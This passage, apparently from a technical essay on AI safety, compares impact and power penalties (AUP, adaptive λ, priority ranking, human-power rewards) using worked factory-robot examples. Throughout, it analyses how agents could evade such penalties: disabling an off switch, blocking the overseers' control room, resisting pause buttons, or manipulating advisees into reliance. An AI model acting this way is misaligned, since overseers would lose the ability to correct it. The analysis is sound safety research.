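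This scaling explains why an agent in the grids stopped going to the goal square once λ was above 1. Suppose delivering the crate earns 1 and ends the run. The robot can then earn nothing more for any goal, so both auxiliary Q-values fall to 0. The penalty is 16.29 before scaling and exactly 1 after it, so the robot earns 1 − λ. At λ = 1.2, delivering the crate would earn −0.2 and doing nothing would earn 0, so the robot never delivers it.

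The threshold is the same for any number or choice of auxiliary goals, because losing everything always makes the fraction 1. If the delivery earned 5, the threshold would be 5. This gives designers a fixed reference point, but this is because the set-up oddly penalises the robot as much for finishing its job as for ruining all its prospects.

### Why the penalty shrinks for a stronger agent

The denominator grows with the agent's abilities, so a strong agent receives a smaller penalty than a weak one for the same absolute gain. Turner considered this a flaw in his formula. Suppose attainable utility is the agent's chance of achieving a goal, which lies between 0 and 1.

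| Rise in attainable utility | Size of the change | Penalty after scaling, before λ | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Falls to a fifth |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.1 | Falls to a tenth |

The second rise is penalised an eighth as much, but Turner suspects it is the more worrying. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by becoming more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. By then it has used up the easy improvements, and each further gain requires more resources. Getting from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power away from people, since they are the main remaining reason the agent might fail.

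For a very capable agent, nearly every change in its power might look small. Turner points to the debate about confining such an AI to an isolated computer, in which many people expect it could talk its way out. If so, confinement barely lowers its attainable utility, and little short of shutdown would lower it much.

This is why his revised formula instead divides by what the agent would lose by idling. If the best action takes the agent from 0.9 to 0.99, with no immediate reward and hardly any discounting, the agent gains 0.09 and would lose 0.09 by idling, so the fraction is 1. If the best action takes it from 0.5 to 0.9, the fraction is 0.4/0.4, which is also 1. The penalty no longer shrinks as the agent grows stronger, but it now hardly distinguishes a large gain from a small one.

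### Lowering λ until the agent is useful

Designers could start with a λ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful, rather than calculating the right value. Turner and colleagues suggest this as a way to reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Whether this works depends on which plan the agent comes to prefer first as λ falls.

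Suppose the robot can do nothing, deliver a crate for a reward of 0.5, or take over the city's warehouses for a reward of 1. Before it is multiplied by λ, the penalty is 1 for the delivery and 10 for the takeover. Delivering beats doing nothing once λ is below 0.5. The takeover beats delivering only when λ is below about 0.056, because its extra reward of 0.5 must exceed λ times its extra penalty of 9. The designers can therefore lower λ to a ninth of the value at which the robot becomes useful before it becomes dangerous.

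| Takeover's penalty before λ | Values of λ at which the robot delivers the crate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.056 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 2 | None |

In the last row, the robot goes straight from doing nothing to taking over the warehouses, even though the takeover has twice the penalty of the delivery. So the measure has to rank the plans correctly and also leave a large enough gap between their penalties. Turner worked out how large the gap must be when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the penalty of the most impactful acceptable plan, and the acceptable plans differ in reward by at least 0.3, designers can cut λ to a third of the value that first produced an acceptable plan before any catastrophic plan becomes the best choice. They can use this result without listing the catastrophic plans, but they need good reason to believe that the factor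 of ten holds.

Turner hoped that his revised formula would provide it. That looks doubtful, because each step of the agent's best plan has a penalty of about λ under that formula, whether the plan is a delivery or a takeover. A takeover would need about ten times as many steps as a delivery to have ten times the penalty, unless it requires the agent to give up immediate reward.

Lindner and colleagues object that lowering λ in fixed steps can skip the useful range, going from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe. If the robot is useful only when λ is between 0.25 and 0.5, designers who try 1, 0.6 and 0.2 will miss that range. Cutting λ by a quarter each time can't skip a range whose top is at least twice its bottom. But designers would have to know beforehand that the range is that wide, and Lindner and colleagues cite a warning from Armstrong and Levinstein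 that the range can be very small.

The starting value matters too, since a λ of 1 might already be too low. Turner suggests starting with a λ so high that the penalty would barely allow the agent to make one paperclip.

For some measures, no λ is satisfactory. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant, with a reward for production and a penalty for the mass of waste. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste. With a high λ the AI produces nothing, and with a lower one it has a reason to choose the toxic reaction. A measure of power has the same problem if it scores a harmless gain in power, such as learning to program, higher than a harmful one.

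Even with a good measure, people have to recognise when the agent is useful enough and stop lowering λ, although a lower value would let it earn more primary reward. In the grids this was easy, because a run lasted at most 20 steps and anyone could see whether the crate was stuck in the corner. A takeover of the warehouses might start with weeks of ordinary deliveries, which the designers could take as a sign that the current λ is safe. Each new value may also require more training, so a developer in a hurry would be tempted to lower λ in larger steps.

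### Adjusting λ after each observed harm

Overman and Bayati let λ move in both directions while the agent is working. Their penalty, as described earlier, compares overseers' scores for an action with those for a conservative alternative. After each action, a controller observes how much harm was done, $\ell_t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

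Here α is the average harm the designers will tolerate and η sets how quickly λ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, one fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to reverse the increase.

The method comes with a guarantee. Above some value $\bar\lambda$, the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain, so it always takes the conservative action, which by assumption does no harm. From there λ can only fall, so it never climbs more than one update past $\bar\lambda$. Harm above the target raises λ, so a limit on λ is also a limit on the total excess harm. If the starting value $\lambda_0$ is not too high, then after $n$ actions

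$$\text{average harm} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, but the limit can be weak at first. If $\bar\lambda$ is 2 and λ starts at 0, the limit in the example is 26% after 100 actions and 5.2% after 10,000.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on *Hero of Kendrickstone*, one of the text adventures in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, chose the actions. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The conservative action was the one that broke the fewest ethical rules, and only violations beyond that minimum counted as harm. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

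| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the conservative action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The controller kept violations close to each target without anyone choosing λ by hand. With a target of 15%, it prevented about two-fifths of the violations without visibly reducing reward. It slightly missed the 5% target and lost over a quarter of the reward. But the violations were acts such as deception, betrayal and stealing, so the test gives little evidence about gains in power.

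The controller can respond only to harm it observes. In this experiment, separate calls to Sonnet 4.5, the same model that was playing, identified the violations. Overman and Bayati show that random errors and limited delays in reporting weaken the guarantee only a little. But if the observers consistently miss half of the harm, the controller can hold observed harm at 5% while the true figure is 10%. A robot that copies a master key has damaged nothing yet, so its observed harm is 0 and λ falls.

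The scores also have to reflect the danger. If a harmful action is worth 0.5 more to the agent than the conservative one, a penalty of 1 deters it once λ reaches 0.5, but a penalty of 0.01 deters it only once λ reaches 50. Raising λ after the agent has taken over the factory would be too late, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run average is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

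### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi tries to avoid the trade-off altogether. His agent has five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, keeping its impact low as measured by a version of AUP, and doing the task. The agent still adds them up, but the weights are so far apart that no amount of task reward can make up for a failure on a higher-priority objective.

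Suppose the task reward lies between −1 and 1, and the smallest impact that counts is 0.01. The task reward can differ by at most 2 between any two actions, so λ, the weight on low impact relative to the weight on the task, has to be more than 2/0.01 = 200.

Such an agent would turn down any amount of task reward to avoid an impact of 0.01, if it had an option with no impact. It might do very little, since nearly every useful action changes some attainable utility. Nayebi suggests that designers could ignore impacts below a threshold, which would leave room for ordinary work, but choosing the threshold is much the same problem as choosing λ.

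Nayebi's result is clearest for a one-round game in which the agent can act at once, propose an action and wait for the human's answer, or switch itself off. Any optimal agent with these weights waits, leaves the off switch working, makes only true statements and keeps its measured impact to a minimum. It considers the task only after that. If the agent has learned the objectives imperfectly, its chance of failure is at most proportional to the size of the errors.

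Over several rounds, an agent could break a rule now to score better on the same rule later. Suppose it earns 1 for each round in which it defers, loses 1 if it acts without permission, and earns nothing after shutdown. If it defers to a human who is about to switch it off, it earns 1 in total. If it disobeys once and then defers forever, it earns −1 + 9 = 8 with a discount factor of 0.9. Ranking deference above everything else doesn't prevent this, because disobeying once lets the agent defer more later.

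Nayebi's theorem for several rounds excludes such trades by assuming that the safety margin for each priority is larger than a limit on what the agent could gain later. In the 2026 version of the paper, this limit is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, counting the task's at its largest possible reward. The margin for low impact is at most that objective's own weight, $w_4$, and the three objectives above it all have larger weights. The assumption therefore requires at least

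$$w_4 > \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot 4w_4$$

which is true only if γ is below 1/9. A reward one step away would have to count for less than a ninth of a reward now, whereas the grid experiments used a γ of 0.996. As stated, the theorem doesn't cover an agent that plans far ahead, which is the kind most likely to find a reason to resist shutdown.

Nayebi also proves that an agent can accept every correction and still do harm on average. To rule that out, he assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutting it down at the start would do no harm on average. He presents the design as a guide to what developers should estimate, not as a finished method for current language models.

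## Whose power should count, the agent's or the overseers'?

Even a well-chosen λ is of little use if the penalty applies to the wrong kind of power. AUP penalises changes in what the agent could achieve, but the overseers mainly need to know whether they can still correct it. The agent's power is a rough proxy for their ability to correct it, since one can change without the other.

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The first is the agent's power to achieve things, which attainable utility and empowerment measure. The second is the agent's power over the overseers, which is how much it could change their prospects, for example by locking them out of the building. The third is the overseers' power to correct the agent, which is their ability to stop it, switch it off or change its goal if they try.

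An agent that gains power over its overseers often becomes harder to correct, but not always. A robot that controls a factory's heating has some power over everyone who works there, but they can still switch the robot off. Overseers can also become less able to correct the robot without it doing anything or gaining any new way to affect them, for example if its off switch rusts through.

### Four actions in the factory

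Suppose the robot is beside the press again, with a discount factor of 0.9 and the same two auxiliary goals of running the press and waiting in the loading bay. It could do any of four things.

The robot could disable its off switch just before a shutdown. It could learn to drive faster, which would get crates to the overseers sooner without making the switch harder to use. It could also drive into the press, which would take abilities away from everybody, though the switch would still work. The robot would then have slightly less power over the overseers, because it could no longer threaten to damage the press.

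In the fourth possibility, the robot puts down a heavy crate against the door of the control room, where the overseers keep the console for changing its goal. The robot can push the crate aside, but the overseers can't. Putting the crate down takes no longer than idling, and neither auxiliary goal involves the control room, so the two Q-values are 9 and 7.29, the same as if the robot did nothing.

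| What the robot does | Robot's power | Its power over the overseers | Overseers' power to correct it | AUP penalty before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the switch just before a shutdown | Rises | Rises | Falls | 16.29 |
| Learns to drive faster | Rises slightly | About the same | The same | 0.81 |
| Blocks the control room | The same | Rises | Falls | 0 |
| Drives into the press | Mostly falls | Falls slightly | The same | 9.81 |

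AUP deals well with the off switch and the press. But it assigns zero penalty to blocking the control room, even though this stops the overseers from changing the robot's goal.

Adding an auxiliary goal that involves the control room would help only a little. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends in that room, which is one move away. The Q-value is 8.1 if the robot idles and 7.29 if it blocks the door, because it would then have to push the crate aside before going in. The penalty would be 0.81, the same as for the driving lesson. It would be this small because the robot is stronger than the people, so a crate that shuts them out for good would delay it only briefly.

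AUP also can't detect the loss of the console itself. Each Q-value is calculated as if the robot will pursue the auxiliary goal from the next step on, so the result is the same whether or not anybody could give the robot a new goal.

### The objection to measuring human power

AUP's formula could use people's attainable utilities instead of the agent's. Turner considered this in 2018. The commenter who had proposed the flat penalty of 1.01 objected that an agent that loses reward for any change in what people can achieve would never help anybody, because helping people changes what they can achieve. The commenter added that AUP would have the same fault to the extent that the agent's abilities resemble ours.

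Turner replied that people's approval affects the penalty. People are more likely to switch off an agent if they dislike what it is doing, and being switched off changes its attainable utility. An action they dislike can therefore incur a larger penalty than one they like, even though the formula contains no human values. The commenter thought this helped only in some circumstances. If an asteroid were about to destroy everything, an AUP agent couldn't stop it, even if it knew that people wanted it to. And if approval had a strong effect, the commenter would regard AUP as a way of learning human values, which AUP was supposed to do without.

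The original objection applies only to a penalty on changes in both directions. If an agent loses reward only when people's power falls, it can help them without penalty. But it then has to estimate what people can do, which is harder than estimating what it can do itself.

### Measuring a human and an AI side by side

AUP's substitution would be easier to defend if agents usually gained power at people's expense. In a series of forum posts, Edouard Harris tested whether they do by extending POWER, the average ability to achieve random goals, to a simulated human and a simulated AI on the same grid. The AI was dominant. Their goals were independent, so the goals themselves did not make them rivals.

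On a grid of nine squares, the human and the AI still tended to compete for useful positions. In a later post, Harris used a larger, more complicated grid and found that the conflict became stronger when they couldn't occupy the same square.

These results somewhat support penalising an agent's gains, since they suggest that an agent with an arbitrary goal tends to want positions that leave people worse off. But designers can't tell from a tendency across random goals whether a particular gain is harmful. Harris also considers the set-up a useful model of the extreme case but a poor model of the period leading up to it. The results also don't help with the blocked door, where the robot gains nothing by AUP's measure.

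### Penalising power over others

One agent's power over another can also be measured directly. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define it as how much one agent could reduce another's expected reward by acting as harmfully as possible for a single step:

$$\text{power of } j \text{ over } i = \big(i\text{'s reward if } j \text{ acts as usual}\big) - \big(i\text{'s reward if } j \text{ does its worst for one step}\big)$$

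In a small illustrative game, a player can choose a move that earns 3 but lets an opponent reduce that to 0, or a move that always earns 2. The first move gives the opponent a power of 3 and the second gives it none. With a penalty weight of λ on the opponent's power, the first move is worth 3 − 3λ and the second is still worth 2, so the player prefers the second move when λ is above 1/3.

Li and Dennis then trained pairs of agents to make soup in a game based on Overcooked. One agent could fetch only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needed three of the same ingredient. Each agent had a private pot some distance away, and both could use a closer, shared pot. If one agent used the shared pot, the pair could make nine soups in 105 steps, compared with eight if both used their private pots. But the other agent could then spoil a soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient.

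| Training | Task reward | Power over the first cook | Power over the second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| With a penalty on power, λ = 0.25 | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

On average over five runs, the penalty reduced each agent's power over the other by about 60% and the agents' task reward by 10%.

In a more dangerous version, mixing the ingredients caused an explosion that cost 100,000 points. Without a penalty, the agents' power over each other averaged about 140,000 in one direction and 242,000 in the other. With a penalty at λ = 0.0001, both figures fell below 140, and the task reward fell from 104.7 to 94.2. So a small λ was enough when the possible harm was very large.

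The penalty was hard to apply. To calculate it, Li and Dennis needed a simulator they could reset, so that they could compare what happened with what would have happened under sabotage. They tried a simpler method, which occasionally made the other agent sabotage the work during training. In the explosive version, sabotage happened on only about one step in 10,000, and the agents' combined power over each other was hardly lower than with no penalty.

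Li and Dennis apply the penalty in every state, including states the agents would reach only after something had gone wrong. If the penalty on power applied only in the starting state, the agents would have no reason to limit each other's power after one had failed, and might go back to depending on that agent. Overseers would want the same protection, since a robot that has misbehaved once deserves less trust.

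However, designers can't apply this penalty unchanged to a factory robot, because the agents in these experiments limit the power that others have over *them*. An overseer who can press the off switch can reduce the robot's expected reward for a delivery from 0.81 to 0 in one step, so she has a power of 0.81 over it. A robot trained like the cooks would lose reward for being within reach of a working switch.

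Designers would have to reverse the penalty, so that the robot loses reward for its power to harm the overseers. That power was easy to calculate for the cooks, who shared one reward function. To calculate it for people, the designers would need to know what the overseers value. If they knew that exactly, they could have given the robot the right goal from the start.

The definition can also miss a lasting loss of control. It allows only one step of harmful behaviour, and Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work. It also measures power by comparing the first agent's available actions, so that agent has no power over the other if every action leaves the other equally badly off. Suppose the robot has welded the control-room door shut and can neither reopen it nor make things worse. By this definition, its power over the overseers would be zero, although they would still be locked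 out.

### Rewarding an agent for people's power

Designers could reward an agent for what people are able to do, instead of penalising it for what it might do to them. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe an AI whose only objective is to increase human power. Their 2026 paper derives a revised version from a list of conditions that a good measure should meet. The AI has no task reward, and it uses a broad set of goals that people might have rather than trying to work out what anybody wants.

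The measure begins with what Heitzig and Potham call goal-attainment capability, written $C_h^g(s)$. This is the chance that person $h$, starting from state $s$, would achieve goal $g$ if they were trying to, with a discount for each step of delay. It depends on how the AI would respond and on how the person would really behave, including any mistakes they would make. A person's power is then

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

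where ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, which makes reliable options count for more. A goal that a person can certainly achieve adds 1 to the sum, while two goals that they could each achieve half the time add only 1/4 each.

Suppose an overseer might want crates sent to any of four bays, and chooses the bay at the console. Ignoring delay, her power in four situations is as follows.

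| What the robot does | Chance that she gets each bay if she wants it | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the console | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Follows it so that she gets the right bay nine times in ten | 0.9 each | 3.24 | 1.70 |
| Always uses the first bay | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks a bay at random | 0.25 each | 0.25 | −2 |

If the robot blocks the control room and always uses the first bay, she loses 2 bits, whereas the AUP penalty for blocking the door was zero. She loses them even if she is happy with the first bay today, because the measure depends on what would happen if she wanted another one. By contrast, AUP barely penalises the robot for disabling a switch that the overseers are unlikely to use that day.

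More controls don't always give people more power by this measure. Suppose the overseer sometimes presses the wrong button, but is about 7.4 times as likely to press the right one as any particular wrong one. With six buttons, each for a different outcome, her power is about 1.1 bits. With a hundred, she rarely presses the right one, and her power falls to about −1.05 bits. This is sensible for a measure of correction, since an override that nobody can find in time is of little use.

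For their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and the square that person wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to help without being told the person's goal, at least in a tiny world with one person. Heitzig and Potham didn't test whether the robot would let anybody switch it off.

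### Protecting the people with least power

With several people, the AI needs a rule for combining their power. If it just added up their bits, it could take away one person's every choice and make up for it by giving more to somebody else. Heitzig and Potham instead use

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where ξ, a positive number, sets how strongly the AI avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1/2 + 1/2, so $P$ is 0. If the AI takes away the first person's only choice and gives the second person 10 bits, the sum is 1 + 1/1,024 and $P$ falls just below 0. No gain for the second person, however large, can make up for the first person's loss.

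This protection weakens as more people benefit. With three people who have 1 bit each and ξ = 1, the AI could improve its score by taking one person's last choice if it left the other two with more than 2 bits each. To protect one person against any gain to 1,000 others, ξ would have to be almost 10. The designers therefore have to decide how much each person's power should count, and a few overseers could easily lose power if a robot serves thousands of customers.

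### Does the ability to correct the agent follow?

Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to accept correction because it aims to increase human power, without needing a separate rule. A person can achieve more goals if the AI does what they tell it to. The AI also has a reason to commit itself to following orders, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond.

The AI may even ask for confirmation before acting. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the AI acts on the first order, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891. If it asks for confirmation once, the chance rises to 0.964. Asking a second time would lower the chance slightly, to 0.958, because the extra delay would outweigh the benefit of catching more mistakes.

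An off switch is a harder case, because a person who uses it loses the AI's help. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most cases the AI leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. It also disables the pause button if it predicts that people will use it too often or estimates that its help is valuable enough.

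We can work out how often is too often. Suppose an overseer has 2 bits without the robot's help and 5 with it, and a working pause button adds 1 bit in either case. For one person, the formula for long-term power scores a moment at which she has $I$ bits as $-2^{-I}$, if we set the remaining parameters to 1. If the robot disables the button, it always scores −1/32. If the button works and she pauses the robot for a fraction $p$ of the time, a very patient robot scores on average

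$$-\left(\frac{1-p}{64} + \frac{p}{8}\right)$$

This is better than −1/32 only if $p$ is less than 1/7. The robot therefore disables the button if it expects her to pause it more often than that. If its help were worth 10 bits instead of 3, the limit would be 1/1,023. The 2026 paper gives a more lenient limit of about 1/11 for help worth 10 bits, but its proof uses the number of bits, $I$, where the definition has $2^I$.

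Both limits are worrying. A robot is more likely to disable the button if it overestimates its own usefulness or if its overseers keep trying to pause it, which is when they most need the button. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it, but they are unsure whether this is undesirable, since the AI would refuse only when doing so increased human power by their measure. This does little to reassure overseers who suspect that the AI's estimate of that power is wrong.

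The switch's measured value also depends on how the designers list people's goals. Suppose an overseer can achieve 1,000 production targets, and the list has one more goal, that the robot is off. Losing the switch then lowers her measured power by only about 0.0014 bits. If the designers instead list every target twice, once with the robot on and once with it off, and she can achieve them all, losing the switch lowers it by a full bit. Heitzig and Potham recognise that listing some goals in more variations than others can distort the measure, and suggest deriving the goals from the states of the world model instead. The result would then depend on how finely that model divides up the world.

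An AI that increases human power might still gain more for itself. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI that does research and shares its findings, some of which only it can understand. They also warn that an AI might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them cooperate. Those people could achieve more but would understand their situation less well, which could make it harder to notice that the AI needed correcting.

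### The people an assistant leaves out

An agent that increases one person's power can reduce somebody else's. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants in grid worlds with two simulated people, a user the assistant was meant to help and a bystander. Both people earned reward for reaching the same goal square, and both could stand on it at once, so they had no reason to compete.

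Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that didn't know what its user or a bystander wanted. They tried four objectives, each rewarding the assistant for increasing the user's influence or range of options. One was an estimate of empowerment, and another counted the states the user could reach. In one grid, the assistant could push and pull boxes, and under all four objectives it used one to block a hallway the bystander needed. The bystander lost both influence and reward. In other grids, the assistant had no body but could move blocks from anywhere or freeze the bystander for four steps.

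The assistant harmed the bystander without trying to, because its objective didn't count the bystander's prospects. This is the same mistake as in the blocked control room example, except that here the agent was trained to help a person. The mistake could easily affect overseers too. Suppose the factory robot increases the power of the floor manager who gives it jobs, while a safety officer has the authority to stop it. If the robot's objective covers only the manager, the safety officer's power doesn't count, just as the bystander's prospects didn't.

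Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the joint empowerment of both people. This protected the bystander very effectively, but the user earned significantly less reward than before. Heitzig and Potham's measure counts everybody and gives extra weight to those with little power, so it should also discourage the assistant from blocking the hallway. But their experiment included only one person, so it couldn't measure how much less useful their AI would become by protecting others.

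### What should the penalty or reward depend on?

None of these quantities gives the right answer in every case. The overseer in the earlier example has 2 bits of power without the robot's help, 5 with it, and 1 more from a working pause button. If she is about to pause the robot, it can let her, which leaves her with 3 bits while it is paused, or it can disable the button and keep working, which leaves her with 5.

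A reward for her power at that moment favours disabling the button. So does a penalty on losses in her total power, because the robot has given her 2 more bits than she would have had if it had done nothing. AUP does better here because it penalises the robot for keeping abilities that it would otherwise have lost. But AUP doesn't penalise the robot for blocking the control room, which both measures of her power would count as a loss.

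A penalty on losses in her power to *correct* the robot would cover both cases, as long as the agent can't offset those losses with gains elsewhere. One simple version would penalise any drop in the chance that a correction would succeed if the overseers tried it. Disabling the button or blocking the only door would reduce this chance from 1 to 0, while a driving lesson would leave it unchanged. Nayebi's separate reward for keeping the off switch working is based on a similar idea.

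| What the designers use | What the agent has to estimate | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on gains in the agent's power | What it could achieve itself | Ignores the blocked door and penalises harmless skills |
| Penalty on losses in the overseers' total power | What the overseers could achieve, with and without the agent | Allows the agent to disable a switch if its help is worth more |
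| Penalty on losses in the overseers' power to correct the agent | Whether a correction would succeed if they tried | Ignores other damage, such as a broken press |
| Reward for human power | What everybody could achieve, and how to weigh one person against another | Can give the agent a reason to keep itself running, and harms anybody left out |

Unlike AUP, the last three approaches need a model of people. An agent can learn its own Q-values by practising driving around a factory, but it is harder for it to learn how people would behave in an emergency, whether they would notice a fault in time, or whether they could move a heavy crate. If the robot wrongly believes the overseers can move the crate, it will expect no penalty for leaving the crate against the door. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model of how people behave. Regular shutdown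 drills would give the agent some evidence about people's abilities, but only for the kinds of correction the overseers had thought to practise.

Rewarding human power also requires a set of possible goals and a rule for comparing people. Penalising the loss of the overseers' ability to correct the agent requires much less, because it covers only a few things the overseers might try to do. This makes it the most promising of the four approaches for protecting that ability. Designers would still need another way to protect the press.

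The main weakness of a penalty on the overseers' loss of power is that it applies only when they lose some ability to correct the agent. A robot could collect keys, money and allies for months without affecting the off switch, then disable it in a single move. A penalty on the robot's own gains would discourage the earlier steps, so there is a case for using both. The penalty for reducing the overseers' ability to correct the agent could be heavy, since useful work rarely requires doing so, while a lighter penalty on the agent's gains would still allow ordinary improvements.

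Even together, the two penalties depend on the overseers knowing when to act. An overseer who doesn't realise the robot is putting crates in the wrong bay can still press the switch, but she has no reason to. The same is true if she has come to rely on the robot's advice about whether anything is wrong. In both cases, she could correct the robot if she tried, so the measure would show no loss.

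## Can an agent gain influence over its overseers through advice alone?

An overseer who relies on the robot's advice may never use its off switch, even though the switch still works. This reliance builds up over many messages. Suppose the robot tells her every morning whether yesterday's crates went to the right bays, and it is nearly always right. In January she still checks the bays herself, but by December she has stopped. A stepwise penalty compares the effect of each message with the effect of staying silent that morning, and each difference is tiny. If designers ignored impacts below a threshold, as Nayebi suggests, the penalty could be zero all year.

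A long-standing proposal for making AI safe is to restrict it to answering questions, because people can ignore its answers. Oberman tests this reasoning with a mathematical model in which people gradually stop ignoring the answers.

### How reliance grows

In the model, an adviser sends a person one message per round. With probability ε, the person does what the message recommends, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. So ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from round to round:

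$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor $1-\varepsilon_t$ slows the growth of ε as less independent behaviour remains. If η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, the first message raises ε from 0 to 0.01, and 100 such messages raise it to 0.63. Oberman gives the example of somebody who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds them reliable, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

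Oberman measures the person's power by what they can guarantee no matter what the adviser says. For any goal, this is the value of the person's best plan if the adviser sends the most damaging messages it can. The adviser's power is how far its messages could shift what the person does and where they end up from the person's default.

In his worked example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy alternative worth 0. In the factory, the hard task could be checking the robot's crates, and the easy alternative could be skipping the check. Without advice, an overseer checks every time and gets 1 per round. If she follows the advice with probability 0.3 and the robot always tells her to skip the check, she gets 0.7 per round on average. More generally, if she follows the advice with probability ε, her guaranteed value is 1 − ε, and the robot can lower the chance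 of a check by ε.

If the robot always recommends checking, she gets the full 1 per round, but she can still guarantee only 0.7. She would have no protection if its advice changed.

Oberman proves that a higher ε never increases what the person can guarantee and never reduces the adviser's power. The proof requires that the adviser can recommend anything the person might do. Otherwise, more influence could reduce the adviser's power, as it would if the adviser wanted the crates checked but could only say "skip it". A language model can recommend almost anything, so this condition seems reasonable.

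### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

The adviser's reward is the person's approval. Oberman assumes that approval rises with ε because people who rely on an adviser question its answers less. Each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. In the example, the reliance-building answer immediately lowers approval by 0.1. It also raises ε by up to 0.01, and this increase raises approval by the same amount in every later round.

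With a discount factor of 0.95, one such message at the start of a 15-round session brings later approval worth 0.097, less than the 0.1 the adviser gives up by sending it. In a 16-round session, it brings 0.102. The adviser's best policy is therefore never to build reliance in 15-round sessions, but to do so in 16-round ones.

Nothing dramatic happens in the sixteenth round, though. The same calculation for other lengths shows how gradually the influence grows, if ε starts at 0 and doesn't fade:

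| Rounds in the session | Messages that build reliance | ε at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 54 | 0.42 |
| No limit | 64 | 0.47 |

The adviser sends all these messages first, then gives only helpful answers, because each further message would build less reliance than the last. A more patient adviser keeps sending them for longer. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no session limit, it stops when ε is about 0.9.

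The figures are illustrative and the threshold depends heavily on them, so designers can't treat 15 rounds as a safe length for a real system. If each message built reliance ten times as fast, three rounds would be enough to make building it worthwhile. If reliance faded by 5% per round, the adviser in the example would never build it, however long the session. More generally, the same reward can produce an honest adviser in short relationships and a manipulative one in long ones, so testing an agent only in short sessions could miss the manipulation.

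### Limits on each message

Oberman considers a rule that no message may shift the overseer's next action and its result by more than ε, the current probability that the overseer follows the message. Every message passes, because a message changes what the overseer does only if the overseer follows it. Telling the overseer to skip a check lowers the chance of a check by 0.01 when ε is 0.01 and by 0.47 when ε is 0.47, and the rule allows the message in both cases.

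A fixed limit of 0.05 would block the second message, but by then the overseer would already rely on the robot. The messages that build this reliance can recommend what she would have done anyway. Such messages don't change her behaviour at the time, so no limit on the immediate effect would block them.

Penalising reliance itself could work, even if the robot builds it in small steps. In the example with no limit on the session, the adviser loses 0.1 by sending its first reliance-building message and gains 0.19 from later approval, a net gain of 0.09. The message raises ε by 0.01, so a penalty of λ times the rise would remove the incentive if λ were above 9. AUP's penalty could cover such a rise if its auxiliary goals depended on what the overseer does and the agent's model predicted her growing habit. But the designers would need a good estimate of that habit. They could occasionally give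 overseers deliberately wrong advice and count how often the overseers follow it.

### What caps and resets can do

A rule from outside the conversation could keep ε below a fixed cap. For example, a factory might require overseers to make most decisions before they hear the robot's advice. If the cap is $\bar\varepsilon$ and each round is worth at most 1, Oberman shows that reliance can reduce the value a person can guarantee by at most

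$$\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the most anyone can earn in total is 20. A cap of 0.01 limits the loss to 4, but a cap of 0.05 limits it only to 20, which is no protection in the worst case. With the 0.05 cap, the overseer in the checking example would lose only 5% of her value. The general limit is much weaker because it must also cover cases where one bad decision spoils every later round.

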